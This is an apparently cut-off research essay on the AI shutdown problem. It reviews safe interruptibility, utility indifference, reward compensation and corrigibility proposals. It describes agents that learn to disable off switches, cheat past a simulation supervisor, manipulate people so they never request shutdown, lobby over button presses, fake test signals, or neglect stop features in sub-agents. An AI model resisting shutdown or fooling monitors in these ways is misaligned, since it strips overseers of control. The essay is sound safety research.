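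Even a good classifier would go out of date. An AI that runs on one computer may think of shutdown as that computer losing power. Once it has learned to run on twenty, it may think of one computer losing power as losing a twentieth of its capacity, and may represent a real shutdown in a way that wasn't in the classifier's training data. Programmers would have to keep labeling new examples as long as the AI kept learning, and notice each change in its thinking before it made a plan that depended on that change.

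## How indifference is lost as the agent learns

Besides turning a brain-like AI off for good, programmers will use the shutdown button to stop it for repairs, or to take over its motors when it is about to break something, and then let it carry on. The AI learns from these interruptions, so even if it is indifferent to the button at first, it may not stay indifferent after many presses.

Orseau and Armstrong (2016), in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, illustrate the problem with a warehouse robot. It earns 0.6 for sorting boxes inside and 1 for carrying in a box from outside. But it rains half the time, and when it does, a person shuts the robot down and carries it indoors, so it earns nothing. With these interruptions, a trip outside brings 0.5 on average, so the robot learns to stay inside, even though its reward function still ranks carrying above sorting.

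Programmers might try deleting the interrupted trips from the robot's training data. Orseau and Armstrong warn that this is likely to introduce another bias. For example, if people mostly interrupt trips that are going badly, the remaining trips make the outdoors look better than it is. In *Enter the Matrix*, Riedl and Harrison (2017) consider switching off learning when the button is pressed, but object that if this ends the trial, the agent still collects less reward in that trial than it otherwise would.

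### Safe interruptibility

Orseau and Armstrong's solution is to model an interruption as a change to the agent's own behavior rather than an event in its world. Pressing the button makes the agent temporarily follow an "interruption policy", such as stepping back from a cliff, instead of the policy it has learned. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017), which extends the idea to several agents, notes that programmers can make any agent obey in this way. The difficulty is what the agent learns while it is being interrupted.

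An agent is safely interruptible if, however often people have interrupted it, it comes to act as if nobody will ever do so again. The test compares, at each moment, the future reward from the agent's learned policy with the future reward from the best possible policy starting at the same point, assuming no further interruptions in either case. The gap between them must shrink to zero over time. Armstrong and O'Rourke call this kind of behavior "effective disbelief" and produce it by adjusting rewards, whereas Orseau and Armstrong get it from the learning rule, without any compensation.

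They compare two standard algorithms, Q-learning and Sarsa. Both store an estimated value for every action in every situation, and after each action they move its estimate toward a target:

Q-learning target = reward + discount × value of the best next action

Sarsa target = reward + discount × value of the next action actually taken

If we ignore the discount, the value of going outside is the 0 it earns plus the value of the robot's next action. The best next action is to carry a box, worth 1. Q-learning is off-policy, which means it can learn the value of the best behavior while the agent does something else. It therefore values going outside at 1, even if a person then shuts the robot down, and the robot keeps going out. Sarsa is on-policy, so it learns the value of what the agent actually does, including interruptions. Because the next action is a forced shutdown half the time, Sarsa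 values going outside at only 0.5, and the robot stays in.

Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible and Sarsa is not. Their repaired version, "Safe Sarsa", changes one term in the update. During an interruption, it uses an action drawn from the agent's own policy instead of the forced action. The robot then values going outside based on the box it would have carried if it had not been interrupted.

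The proof requires the agent to keep exploring. The robot can learn that carrying a box is worth 1 only by sometimes carrying one, which it can't do if people stop it on every trip. Orseau and Armstrong therefore have the agent ignore some presses at random. The probability that a press takes effect starts below 1 and rises toward 1. One schedule that satisfies their proof is 1 − c/log t, where t is the number of steps so far and c is a constant no greater than 1. If c is 1, the agent still ignores about 7% of presses after a million steps. With a smaller c, the agent ignores fewer presses but has fewer chances to explore. Whether the probability could rise faster is an open question.

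An emergency stop that fails one time in fourteen is too unreliable, so a real AI would have to get its uninterrupted experience another way, such as by operating where programmers can safely leave it alone.

### What the algorithms did in experiments

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) includes a small test of safe interruptibility. An agent on a grid gains 50 points for reaching a goal and loses 1 for every step. Its path leads through a cell where, half the time, an interruption holds it in place until the episode ends, and it keeps losing 1 point per step. The agent can prevent this by first stepping on a button that disables the interruption. The detour reduces its reward by only 4 points, so an agent that maximizes reward will take it. A safely interruptible agent walks straight to the goal and accepts the risk of being interrupted.

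Leike and colleagues trained two algorithms for a million steps each. A2C, which is on-policy, learned to disable the interruption. Rainbow, a relative of Q-learning, avoided this only after a small change to its code. When the interruption replaced the agent's move to the left with a move up into a wall, the changed code recorded "up". If Rainbow had recorded "left", it would have learned that going left often leaves it stuck, as if the interruption were part of the environment.

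Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, showed that whether an agent learns on-policy or off-policy doesn't predict whether it learns to disable its off switch. They tested two on-policy versions of Sarsa. Virtual Sarsa learns from the action the agent would have chosen next, while Empirical Sarsa learns from the action that took place. Only Empirical Sarsa learned to disable the off switch. They also tested an evolution strategy, which searches for the policy that earns the most total reward, regardless of how the reward comes about.

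| Algorithm | What it learns from | Disabled the off switch? | Drank the whisky? | Under the supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | The best next action | No | Yes | Tried to cheat, and the supervisor stopped it |
| Virtual Sarsa | The next action it would have chosen | No | Yes | Tried to cheat, and the supervisor stopped it |
| Empirical Sarsa | The next action that took place | Yes | No | Chose the simulated task and cheated there |
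| Evolution strategy | Total reward | Yes | No | Behaved well in simulation and cheated in reality |

In the whisky test, a bottle on the agent's path gives a small reward but makes many of its later actions random. The algorithms that ignored the off switch also ignored this damage and drank the whisky. If designers treat injury as another kind of override, an agent that doesn't learn from overrides won't learn to protect itself from injury. Langlois and Everitt point out that designers can avoid this by recording the damage as a change in the world.

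In the supervisor test, the agent could earn 1 extra point by exploiting a flaw in its task. Before the agent acted in reality, a supervisor ran its policy in simulation. If the agent cheated there, the supervisor aborted the real task, with a penalty of 3 points. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa cheated in simulation and received the penalty every time. The evolution strategy earned the most by fooling the supervisor. Langlois and Everitt consider Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa arguably the most desirable, because their failures make the flaw in the reward obvious.

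Virtual Sarsa behaved less consistently than the table suggests, with some runs switching back and forth between disabling the button and leaving it alone. Langlois and Everitt attribute this to a fixed learning rate. A brain-like AI that has to keep up with a changing world could have the same problem, because it can't let its learning rate fall to zero.

### Tests since 2025

More recent experiments have used language models and simulated vehicles. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) gave the off-switch grid to four language models as text, without explaining the rewards or the symbols. Qwen3-235B-Thinking got a nearly perfect safety score. Its reasoning showed that it had mistaken the interruption cell for an item to collect, walked into it, and concluded that it had picked up the item. The two GPT models scored badly on both safety and reward. Çağatan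 and Zhao also trained smaller models by reinforcement learning, but on other grids, so their results don't show how repeated interruptions would change a language model.

Gallego (2026), in *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals*, had Claude Sonnet 4.6 learn from the grid by rewriting its instructions after every three attempts. When it received only its reward, it took the 12-step route over the disabling button and scored 38. When it also received a warning each time it stepped on the button, it switched to the direct 8-step route and scored 42 in the episodes without an interruption. Gemini 3 Flash rarely pressed the button in either case, but typically scored much lower. The warnings taught Claude a useful rule against one particular button, but an agent that follows such a rule may still have an incentive to avoid interruption by other means.

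In *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026) report the experiment closest to compensation. They trained a simulated lunar lander that a supervisor could halt with an emergency stop. In one set of runs, a stop carried no penalty, but the learning code treated it as the end of all future reward. The lander still learned to avoid being stopped, and its success rate at landing collapsed. Their remedy is to add the critic's estimate for the next state, as engineers do for time limits in robot training. *Gymnasium* (2024), a standard software interface for training environments, now provides the separate signals this requires.

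Pronovost and colleagues wanted the lander to learn from its supervisor, not to be indifferent, so in their main experiments they kept a penalty of 1 for each stop. Still, their result confirms that an agent can learn avoidance from uncompensated interruptions even when nobody means them as punishment.

An interruption can also do harm without changing any learned value. *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides* (Conrad, Panda and colleagues, 2026) studies simulated drones that use a memory of recent events to steer around traffic. While a pilot or a safety system overrides the drone, its memory keeps updating on maneuvers it didn't choose. After it regains control, it is more likely to collide. The best of the paper's memory designs that account for interruptions cut these later collisions by 74%. A brain-like AI would also resume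 work with a memory of what happened while someone else was in control, and compensation doesn't address the effects of that memory.

### Compensation from the AI's own critic

Suppose that when programmers press the button, the reward module gives the AI whatever reward its critic predicts, so the prediction error is zero. Two corridors lead to equally good work, worth 10, but the critic overestimates both at 12. In the left corridor, nobody interrupts the AI. It receives 10, so the error is −2 at first, and over many visits the estimate falls to 10. In the right corridor, programmers press the button on every visit. The module gives 12, the error is zero, and the estimate stays at 12. The AI comes to prefer the right corridor, where programmers always interrupt it.

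The critic correctly predicts a reward of 12 for the right corridor. The error is in the baseline, because continuing would have been worth only 10. The AI never continues, so nothing reveals the mistake.

An estimate that is too low has the opposite effect. If the critic's estimate starts at 8 for both corridors, it rises to 10 for the left one and stays at 8 for the right one, where programmers press the button. The AI then avoids the right corridor.

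Now suppose that programmers interrupt only a share q of the visits to the right corridor, chosen at random. The error is zero on those visits and −2 on the rest, so at first the average error is

q × 0 + (1 − q) × (10 − 12) = −2(1 − q).

If the critic corrects a fraction α of each error, the overestimate shrinks on average by a fraction α(1 − q) per visit, so it still disappears, but more slowly. The following figures assume that α is 0.1.

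| Share of visits interrupted | Visits needed to halve the mistake |
|---|---|
| None | 7 |
| 50% | 14 |
| 90% | 69 |
| 99% | 693 |
| All | Never |

Compensation thus needs uninterrupted visits for the same reason that Orseau and Armstrong's agent needs to explore. It also depends on which visits programmers interrupt. Suppose a corridor is worth 20 half the time and 0 the other half, and programmers can tell which it will be but the AI can't. If they interrupt every bad visit, the critic receives 20 on good visits and its own estimate on bad ones. The estimate rises to 20, and so does the compensation. The AI now receives 20 on every visit, although the work there is worth 10 on average. The agent with the mechanical arm had to arrange for its button to be pressed after bad news, whereas here careful programmers press it without the AI arranging anything.

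So far, each corridor has had its own entry in a table. In a neural network, learning about one corridor also changes the estimates for similar ones. If the two corridors look alike, correcting the estimate for the left one may also correct the estimate for the right. But learning elsewhere can push the right corridor's estimate away from the truth, and the compensation will shift with it. *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026) describes a related failure in a task where a learner had to move a cart to a target while a safety controller pulled the cart elsewhere. When the controller overrode the learner too often, learning stalled, apparently because the critic had to extrapolate to actions it had not experienced.

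### A second critic

Programmers could calculate the compensation with a second critic that does not influence the AI's choices. They would train it only on rewards the AI earns while uninterrupted, excluding all compensation. When a button press cuts the work short, the second critic would use its own estimate of the remaining rewards, as the learners of Pardo and colleagues do at a time limit.

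This would help with the AI that learned to keep its laboratory door locked because the main critic's estimate dropped when the programmer walked toward the button. The second critic has learned from days when she walked in and left the button alone, so its estimate barely drops. Compensation based on that estimate teaches the main critic not to expect less reward when she approaches. Failed experiments lower the reward from uninterrupted work, so if one had failed just before she came in, the second critic's estimate would have fallen too, and the module wouldn't compensate the AI for the failure.

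The second critic also makes it harder for the AI to raise its compensation by thinking about an unrealistically promising plan. This works only if programmers base the critic's estimate on the AI's situation and leave out its current plan.

But the second critic still has nothing to learn from in a corridor where programmers always interrupt. If its estimate there starts at 12, it stays at 12 unless experience from other places corrects it. Riedl and Harrison's proposal could supply the missing experience. When the button is pressed, the agent continues in a simulation while people control its real body. The accuracy of the estimate would then depend on the accuracy of the simulation, and an AI that understood its situation might notice the switch.

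The second critic also doesn't solve the problem caused by careful programmers. If they interrupt only the bad visits, it learns only from the good ones and its estimate becomes 20, as the main critic's did. To correct this, programmers would have to let some bad visits finish, or estimate afterwards how the interrupted visits would have ended.

Finally, correct compensation may not be neutral while the AI is still learning. Suppose the second critic has reached the true value of 10 but the main critic still expects 12. Compensation of 10 produces an error of −2 when the button is pressed, so the AI learns that the press is a loss. Compensation of 12 would avoid this but leave the main critic's overestimate in place. The conflict ends when the two critics agree, so programmers could train both in safe surroundings before using the button.

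### What kind of learner the brain is

If the brain learns like Q-learning, an AI modeled on it might ignore interruptions without any compensation. If the brain learns like Sarsa, interruptions will change what the AI expects. Neuroscientists have tried to find out which method the brain's learning resembles by recording dopamine neurons while animals make choices.

Bellot, Khamassi and colleagues (2013), in *Which Temporal Difference learning algorithm best reproduces dopamine activity*, explain how the predictions differ. Suppose an animal sees two levers, worth 10 and 4, and is about to press the one worth 4. The prediction error should reflect a value of 4 if the brain uses Sarsa and 10 if it uses Q-learning. If the brain uses V-learning, the error should reflect an average of the two values, which is 7 if both count equally. Bellot and colleagues note that researchers have interpreted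 the recordings in contradictory ways.

The two best-known results come from different species and different dopamine areas. According to *Striatal dopamine ramping may indicate flexible reinforcement learning with forgetting*, Morris and colleagues found signals that fit Sarsa in the substantia nigra, and Roesch and colleagues found signals that fit Q-learning in the ventral tegmental area. A brain might use both methods, or different species might use different methods.

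*Striatal dopamine signals reflect perceived cue–action–outcome associations in mice* supports Sarsa. After the rules of a task changed, mice kept following the old rule and sometimes made the right choice by mistake. The two algorithms predict different dopamine signals in such trials, and the recordings clearly matched Sarsa. In contrast, *Action-modulated midbrain dopamine activity arises from distributed control policies* (2022) presents a computational model in which the basal ganglia, a group of structures that includes the striatum, learn off-policy from behavior that other brain regions control. A brain-like AI would be in much the same position when a hand-written reflex took over its motors. But the model shows only that the brain could learn off-policy.

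Other experiments suggest that neither algorithm fully explains what dopamine does. *Midbrain dopamine neurons compute inferred and cached value prediction errors* (Sadacca, Jones and Schoenbaum, 2016) found that dopamine neurons in rats responded to signals that had never been paired with reward, so the rats could only have inferred their value. In *Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning*, researchers artificially activated dopamine neurons while rats learned which events followed which signals. The rats learned to associate the signals with the events that followed, but the signals didn't become valuable in themselves. If dopamine normally works this way, the simple critic in Byrnes's design leaves out something important.

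### An AI that never stops learning

A critic built to Byrnes's design learns on-policy, though programmers don't have to copy the brain in this respect. Its prediction error uses the value it expects after whatever actually happens next, so uncompensated interruptions will lower its estimates. Compensation has the same effect as the change that turns Sarsa into Safe Sarsa, because it replaces the value of what the AI was made to do with the value of what it would have done.

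With a Q-learning critic, compensation is unnecessary and could do harm, because the critic would credit it to the action of stopping. Suppose stopping has received a compensation of 12, and uninterrupted visits then lower the value of continuing to 10. The critic's highest estimate is still 12, the value of stopping, so the module gives 12 again at the next press, and uninterrupted visits no longer correct the mistake. Programmers should therefore use either Q-learning or compensation, or at least keep the compensation out of the value of stopping.

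Both remedies become exact only in the long run. Orseau and Armstrong's proof for Q-learning assumes that the world is finite and doesn't change, that the agent visits every part of it infinitely often, and that the learning rate gradually falls toward zero. A brain-like AI would keep meeting new situations and acquiring new skills, so the value of its work would keep changing and its critic's estimates would always be somewhat out of date.

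Suppose the AI is getting better at its job, so the work in both corridors gains 0.01 in value with each visit. With α at 0.1, the estimate for a corridor without interruptions settles about 0.1 below the true value. For a corridor where programmers interrupt 90% of visits, it settles about 1 below. The AI then avoids the corridor with interruptions, even though the compensation matches its estimate every time. If the value of the work were falling instead, the AI would overestimate that corridor's value and seek interruption. More visits don't remove this bias as long as the change continues. Interrupting half the visits instead of 90% would reduce the error from 1 to 0.2, but programmers would have to leave the AI alone more often in places where they had thought it necessary to step in.

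## Why an indifferent agent lets its button fail

Even perfectly accurate compensation gives an agent no reason to keep its shutdown button working. The agent loses nothing when someone presses the button, and it also loses nothing when the button stops working. It won't cut the button's wire, but if the wire comes loose, it has no reason to spend even a minute fixing it. It also has no reason to make sure that the machines and programs it starts will stop, so they may keep running after the agent shuts down.

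Some recent work, such as *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, excludes the repair and preservation of safety measures from its scope. Soares and colleagues made obedient sub-agents one of their five requirements, then proved that utility indifference doesn't satisfy that requirement.

### A saving of one hundredth

Soares and colleagues imagine an agent that is starting a construction project and will write the software for all the heavy machinery. It can include a feature that safely halts the machinery when someone presses the shutdown button, or leave it out. The feature takes a little time to write, so the project is worth 9.99 with it and 10 without it. If someone presses the button, the agent gets a shutdown utility of 1 when the machinery halts and −1,000 when it keeps digging with nobody in control.

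As before, the compensation f is the expected normal utility without a press minus the expected shutdown utility with one.

| Software | Value if no press | Shutdown utility after a press | Compensation f | Total after a press |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the stop feature | 10 | −1,000 | 1,010 | 10 |
| With the stop feature | 9.99 | 1 | 8.99 | 9.99 |

The agent leaves the feature out. The runaway machinery reduces the agent's shutdown utility by 1,001, but f makes up the whole difference. If the designers changed −1,000 to −1,000,000, f would rise to 1,000,010 and the total would still be 10.

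In general, the agent's expected total after a press is U_S + (U_N − U_S) = U_N, so shutdown utility cancels out. By Theorem 6, the agent therefore leaves out the feature if doing so raises normal utility by any amount ε, however small, even if it lowers shutdown utility by an arbitrarily large amount δ. After a press, the agent acts on shutdown utility alone and would stop the machinery, but by then it can't.

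Likewise, if fixing a loose wire in the button reduces the value of the project by 0.01, the agent won't fix it. Soares and colleagues warn that the agent won't accept even a slight inconvenience to stay stoppable whenever it acquires hardware, starts a process or rewrites its own code.

They trace the failure to a conflict between requiring the agent to build only obedient sub-agents and requiring it to maximize normal utility until someone presses the button. A pure maximizer of normal utility would also leave out the stop feature. Designers therefore have to decide how much normal utility the agent should give up to stay stoppable. "As much as it takes" is a bad answer, because the agent might then spend enormous resources repeatedly checking that it could still shut down.

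Soares and colleagues thought this failure was harder to fix than the agent's bets on its own shutdown, because the cancellation is central to how indifference works. They mention a version by Armstrong, then unpublished, that avoids the failure but still makes the agent accept bad gambles. The extra reward that Armstrong and O'Rourke described in 2017 subtracts the reward the agent expects under its new reward function, so the same cancellation happens.

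### The same algebra in a reward module

A brain-like AI has no function f, but the reward module's compensation has the same effect. Suppose someone presses the button partway through the project. The AI has received a reward of 4 without the stop feature, or 3.99 with it, and in both cases its critic predicts 6 more. The module gives a reward of 6 either way, so the totals are 10 and 9.99. The prediction error at the press is zero in both cases, so the critic learns nothing from the machinery that is still running.

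Programmers could make the module subtract 1,000 whenever its sensors detect running machinery after a press. If they then adjust the compensation to bring the error back to zero, they add the 1,000 back, so the penalty has no effect.

If the penalty isn't cancelled, the critic learns from an error of −1,000. It lowers its estimate for leaving out the stop feature, but also for letting anyone press the button. Suppose the AI can prevent every press, and doing so reduces its reward by 0.005. Leaving out the feature and preventing presses is then worth 9.995, compared with 9.99 for including the feature. The uncancelled penalty therefore works only if obstructing people reduces the AI's reward by more than staying stoppable does.

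A hand-written shutdown reflex doesn't solve the problem either, because it can't stop sub-agents such as the excavators. Even if it could, Soares and colleagues point out, halting heavy machinery at once may endanger people nearby, and safely dismantling a half-finished building might require parts of the agent to keep running for days.

### What else an indifferent agent neglects

Carey and Everitt add that an indifferent agent also has no reason to make sure that people give it the right instruction. Their running example is a chatbot trained to keep a person talking for as long as possible. It might open a new chat window when told to stop, or steer the conversation so that the person never tells it to stop.

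They propose a stronger condition, "shutdown instructability", which has three parts:

- **Obedience:** if the person requests shutdown, the agent and all its sub-agents shut down.
- **Vigilance:** the agent ensures that the person requests shutdown whenever, given what they know, they should expect to be better off without it.
- **Caution:** shutting the agent down does the person no harm on average, so the agent can't protect itself by becoming indispensable.

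Carey and Everitt prove that an agent meeting this condition does the person no harm on average. If continuing would be worse than stopping, a vigilant person asks the agent to stop, and an obedient agent stops. Otherwise, continuing is at least as good as stopping. The average result is therefore at least as good as always stopping, and caution ensures that always stopping does no harm.

The condition still permits some manipulation. An agent could cure cancer while manipulating people into giving it more computing power, as long as the overall effect was good for them.

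Utility indifference yields a weak form of instructability, but only under strong assumptions. For instance, the agent's preferred first action must happen to leave it and its sub-agents able to shut down, which rules out the runaway machinery by assumption. Indifference must also happen to keep the person vigilant. In a counterexample, a person wants to shut the agent down half the time, and the agent can gain slightly by manipulating them, which sometimes stops them from asking. The indifferent agent obeys every request it receives, but it still manipulates the person. The person's average result is −0.25, compared with 0 if the agent had shut down.

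A variant called causal indifference, which Carey and Everitt credit to Jessica Taylor, solves the construction problem. It scores a plan by adding its normal utility with the button held unpressed and its shutdown utility with the button held pressed, much as Wentworth's design consults two planners. Software without the stop feature scores 10 − 1,000 = −990, and software with it scores 9.99 + 1 = 10.99, so the agent includes the feature. The agent still has no reason to influence whether the button is pressed, because both utilities count in full whatever people do. But it manipulates the person in the counterexample just as the ordinary indifferent agent does.

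A reward module can't easily copy this, because it rewards what happens, not a press that might have happened. Programmers could approximate it by holding shutdown drills on days chosen by lottery. On those days, the module would score the shutdown without offsetting the score. The AI can't influence the lottery, but it might block the press on a drill day, so the module would have to identify drill days by the lottery's result and count a blocked press as a failure to stop.

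To guarantee instructability directly, Carey and Everitt suggest maximizing reward subject to all three conditions. However, vigilance and caution are defined by what is good for the person. If designers could specify what is good for the person, they could tell the agent to maximize it and would have much less need for a shutdown button. Carey and Everitt hope that approximations will be enough, such as training AI advisers to debate a plan's merits or penalizing actions that are hard to reverse.

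### Whether the agent would keep the correction

An AI that can rewrite itself might remove its own indifference. In 2010, Armstrong suggested keeping the correction as a separate, central piece of code, so that people could check whether each new version of the AI still applied it. He expected an indifferent AI to replace its utility function only with another indifferent one, unless it had a special reason not to, such as a rival's threat to blow up every AI that used the correction.

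He also warned that this was not automatic. The AI might keep the correction but undermine it, for example by raising the score of defecting in worlds where the detonator's quantum measurement never happens.

Holtman tested self-modification in his simulated car factory. He argues that Soares and colleagues got their negative result partly because they placed the utility function outside the agent's world, where nothing could alter it. In his model, the reward function is part of the world, so the agent has to consider what would happen if that function changed.

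In this factory, an electric car earns 1 and a petrol car −2 after the button press. Holtman let the agent change the petrol reward before the press. The agent was indifferent to raising it to 0.5, because it would still have built electric cars. It refused to raise it to 1 or more, which could have changed what it built.

The agent protects its shutdown reward because of how Holtman calculates the penalty half of the compensation. Suppose an agent with the original shutdown reward could earn 8 after a press, but a rewritten agent would earn only 3 by the original standard. The compensation subtracts 8 whether or not the agent is rewritten, so the agent loses 5 by being rewritten. If a machine breaks instead, even an agent with the original reward could earn only 3. The compensation then subtracts 3, and the agent loses nothing. The agent therefore neglects the equipment it would need to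 carry out its shutdown goals, even though it protects the goals themselves.

A large enough bribe can make the agent give up this protection. Holtman invented a creature, the Bribal Cat, that offers the agent free petrol cars if it deletes its compensation. The agent refused four cars but accepted six, and then lobbied to delay the button press. When Holtman added a penalty of 10,000 for any change to the reward function, the agent required 5,006 cars. But a very large penalty would make an agent devote too many resources to protecting its reward function from giant meteorites, and would let an attacker extort payments with barely credible threats.

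These results don't carry over directly to a brain-like AI, because it judges imagined futures by its critic's estimates rather than by its present reward function, as Holtman's agent does. If a brain-like AI has never come to value the compensation code, it may leave the code out when it designs a successor, just as it leaves out a stop feature.

### Holtman's safety layer

When Holtman replaced the fixed payment with compensation that the agent calculated when people pressed the button, the agent didn't lobby at any of the levels of lobbying power he reported. It built petrol cars until the press at the end of the sixth step, then built electric ones.

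But the agent made no preparations for the button press. In one test, it interrupted production at step 6 to build a better petrol line, although it knew that the press would come before it could use the line. In another test, it would lose its ability to build electric cars at step 10 unless it gave up one car at step 3. Without compensation, the agent gave up the car, but with compensation it didn't, so after the press it built electric cars for three steps and then stood idle.

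Holtman's remedy is to deduct 10,000 from *normal* reward in any step in which an agent with the shutdown reward could expect to earn less than 5 from then on. Because the deduction is part of normal reward, the estimate of what continuing would be worth includes it. The agent can avoid the deduction only by staying able to carry out the shutdown task. Hastening or delaying the press doesn't help, so the agent has no new reason to lobby.

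With this addition, the agent gave up the car at step 3. Holtman also offered it a second petrol line run by a sub-agent, a controller that either obeyed stop signals or ignored them, at the same cost. With compensation alone the agent had no preference, but with the deduction it always chose the controller that obeyed. Holtman also tried giving the agent only 90% of the compensation, so that it would care slightly about what happened after a press. It chose the obedient controller, but it also began to lobby again.

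Holtman proves that his agent behaves exactly like a maximizer of normal reward, including the deduction, before the button is pressed, and exactly like a maximizer of shutdown reward afterwards. The proof assumes that the agent always has a best action that leaves its reward function intact, and that nothing in the world reacts to which reward function the agent contains.

When Holtman dropped the assumption about the world's reactions, he found a loophole he calls virtual self-sabotage. The agent builds a device that wrecks electric car production if it detects an agent running on the shutdown reward alone. The device never goes off, because the real agent runs on the combined reward. But the compensation formula subtracts what an agent with only the shutdown reward would earn, and the device makes that amount small. The real agent therefore gains from a button press and lobbies for an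 early one. Holtman closed the loophole with a revised formula. A brain-like AI that earns nothing once it is off has no such penalty to exploit.

Holtman concludes that his agent satisfies all five requirements, but he argues for part of this conclusion instead of proving it. For example, a sub-agent that builds only petrol engines never triggers the shutdown reward, which counts finished cars. Holtman relies on the agent wanting to keep control of its sub-agents because its plans may change. This motive is plausible, but it gives control to the agent and not to the people at the button, and somebody else has to be able to stop the engine line once the agent is off. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025), which changes an agent's goal instead of adding a compensating reward, also lists the corrigibility of new agents among the original requirements.

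Holtman himself notes that an agent can meet every requirement on the list and still lobby for other reasons.

### A reward for a working button

Holtman's deduction requires a running estimate of how well a shutdown would go, which a reward module doesn't have. The module could more easily check that the button works by sending a test signal down the wire every second and registering whether it came back.

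Holtman suggests a design that makes a broken connection safe even if the agent never repairs it. A remote center regularly sends a message, signed with a secret key, that permits the agent to keep working. If the messages stop, the agent treats this as a button press, so a loose wire shuts it down instead of leaving it unstoppable. An indifferent agent still has no reason to maintain the connection, so it may stop more often than its owners would like. To disable the button, it would have to steal the key or break the encryption, either of which would take a lot of effort.

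Programmers could also have the module issue a small reward for as long as the connection works. If this totaled 0.02 over the project, it would outweigh the 0.01 that the AI saves by ignoring a loose wire. The AI would remain indifferent to a button press, because the critic's prediction would come to include this reward and the compensation would cover it.

A familiar objection to penalties is that an agent will look for ways around them. An AI that loses reward when the test signal fails might send back a fake signal. Holtman accepts this risk in a related proposal, which gives the agent negative reward if any object enters a "safety zone" around its computer and message receiver. He expects that an agent might find loopholes in the zone's definition.

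The objection is weaker against a truly indifferent agent. Soares and colleagues had in mind an agent that gains a great deal by staying on. An indifferent agent gains only the effort it saves, so it will fake the signal only if faking is easier than repairing the wire. Programmers can try to make an honest repair the easiest option. Holtman similarly suggests that, for sub-agents, society could ensure that parts with built-in stop functions are always the cheapest to buy.

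This approach works better for a button than for sub-agents, because the module can test one known wire but can't list every program the AI has left on other people's computers. A sensor on the wire also can't detect whether people can still reach the button or whether the AI has persuaded them never to press it.

### Ranking the button above the task

In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Aran Nayebi, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, makes preserving access to the off switch one of the agent's objectives. It ranks second of five by weight, after deferring to people and before telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing the task, in that order. The task score is capped, and Nayebi sets the weights so that no gain on the task can make up for acting without permission, lying or causing irreversible effects.

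The agent plays a game in which it can act at once, wait for a person's approval, or switch itself off. Waiting scores +1 for deference, and the other two options score −1. Nayebi's Theorem 1 proves that, in a single round, the best policy is always to wait, leave the switch alone and tell the truth. The result depends heavily on the deference score, and its drawback is that the agent asks permission before every action.

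The switch objective, as first published in July 2025, penalizes any change in the agent's estimate of the probability that the switch works. It would therefore penalize a repair that raised this estimate from 0.5 to 1 as much as sabotage that lowered it from 1 to 0.5. Programmers could correct this by penalizing only decreases and adding a reward for repairs.

Theorem 3 extends the guarantee to many rounds and to objectives that the agent has learned imperfectly. It limits the probability that the agent ever acts without approval, lies or does something irreversible. But the July version assumes that certain safety margins, calculated from the weights, exceed

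2 × (sum of the weighted maximum scores) × γ / (1 − γ),

where γ is the discount factor, the value today of a reward of 1 in the next round. The smallest margin is less than the fourth weight, and the ranking forces the sum to be more than 4.5 times that weight. The assumption can therefore hold only if γ is below 0.1, which means that the agent values a reward in the next round at less than a tenth of the same reward now. Few long projects would appeal to such an agent.

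The upper bound on the probability of failure also grows very quickly with the number of rounds. One of its factors is the sum 1 + 1/γ + 1/γ² + ..., with one term for each round. If γ is 0.05, this factor is 421 for three rounds and about 540 billion for ten. The theorem therefore guarantees nothing about a long project unless the learning errors are almost zero.

The fourth requirement holds by definition, because Nayebi specifies that every sub-agent the agent creates receives the same five objectives. This rule is sensible for an official "create a sub-agent" command, but an agent that can write files can also write a program without using the command. Nayebi also proves that no algorithm can determine, for every agent that an attacker has altered, whether it will ever misbehave, although checking a limited number of steps is feasible.

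The November 2025 revision presents the work as a complete formal solution to corrigibility, but only "in the off-switch game". A reward module could in principle issue the weighted total, since it is a single number. But truthfulness and the agent's estimate of the switch depend on learned concepts that the module can't read. Deference is easier, because hand-written code could lock the motors until a person pressed an approval button.

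### Wanting people to stay in control

Byrnes proposes giving the AI a direct desire for people to be able to stop it. In *Consequentialism & corrigibility*, he describes an AI that wants to make paperclips. It scores each plan on how well it fits each of two ideas, "there will ultimately be lots of paperclips" and "the humans will remain in control". It then combines the scores and picks a plan that does well on both.

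The word "remain" matters because an AI that wanted people to end up in control could take power now and hand it back a century later. Byrnes wants the AI to care about what happens in the meantime, as people do when they look forward to going to a football game and not just to having been there.

In the construction example, suppose the AI adds the two scores, and including the stop feature raises the score for human control by 0.02 but reduces the value of the project by only 0.01. The AI then includes the feature. Byrnes applies the same reasoning to self-modification. A plan to build a successor that people can't correct would score badly on human control, so the AI would reject it. He admits that this doesn't cover an AI that builds such a successor by accident.

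The proposal drew criticism for being too vague to test. One commenter asked Byrnes to write the preference down mathematically and try it in a toy environment. The commenter also asked whether an AI would still do anything useful if its desire for human control were strong enough to be safe, and whether it might still favor plans that make people slightly less likely to press the button.

Another commenter pointed out that control is about what *would* happen if people chose to press the button. An AI that only wants presses and shutdowns to coincide could achieve that by manipulating people into never pressing the button. Causal indifference addresses this point by evaluating both positions of the button.

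Byrnes replied that he was offering a research direction and not a plan. He had meant to rebut the claim that no capable AI could have such a preference, and he thinks human brains show that vague concepts can guide skillful planning. He doesn't know how to formalize the idea, and he said in the discussion that he had become somewhat more skeptical of it over the previous two years. Rewarding thoughts about human control would also require a classifier, which would have the same problems as one that recognizes shutdown in a plan.

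Without compensation, the desire for human control has to outweigh everything the AI expects to gain by continuing to work. Accurate compensation removes that gain for an AI that cares about reward, so the desire has to outweigh only small savings, such as the hundredth of a point for leaving out a stop feature. Even a weak desire might then be enough. An AI that values the cure or the building for its own sake would need a stronger desire, because compensation doesn't make up for unfinished work.

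## Other shutdown rewards that could fill the same place

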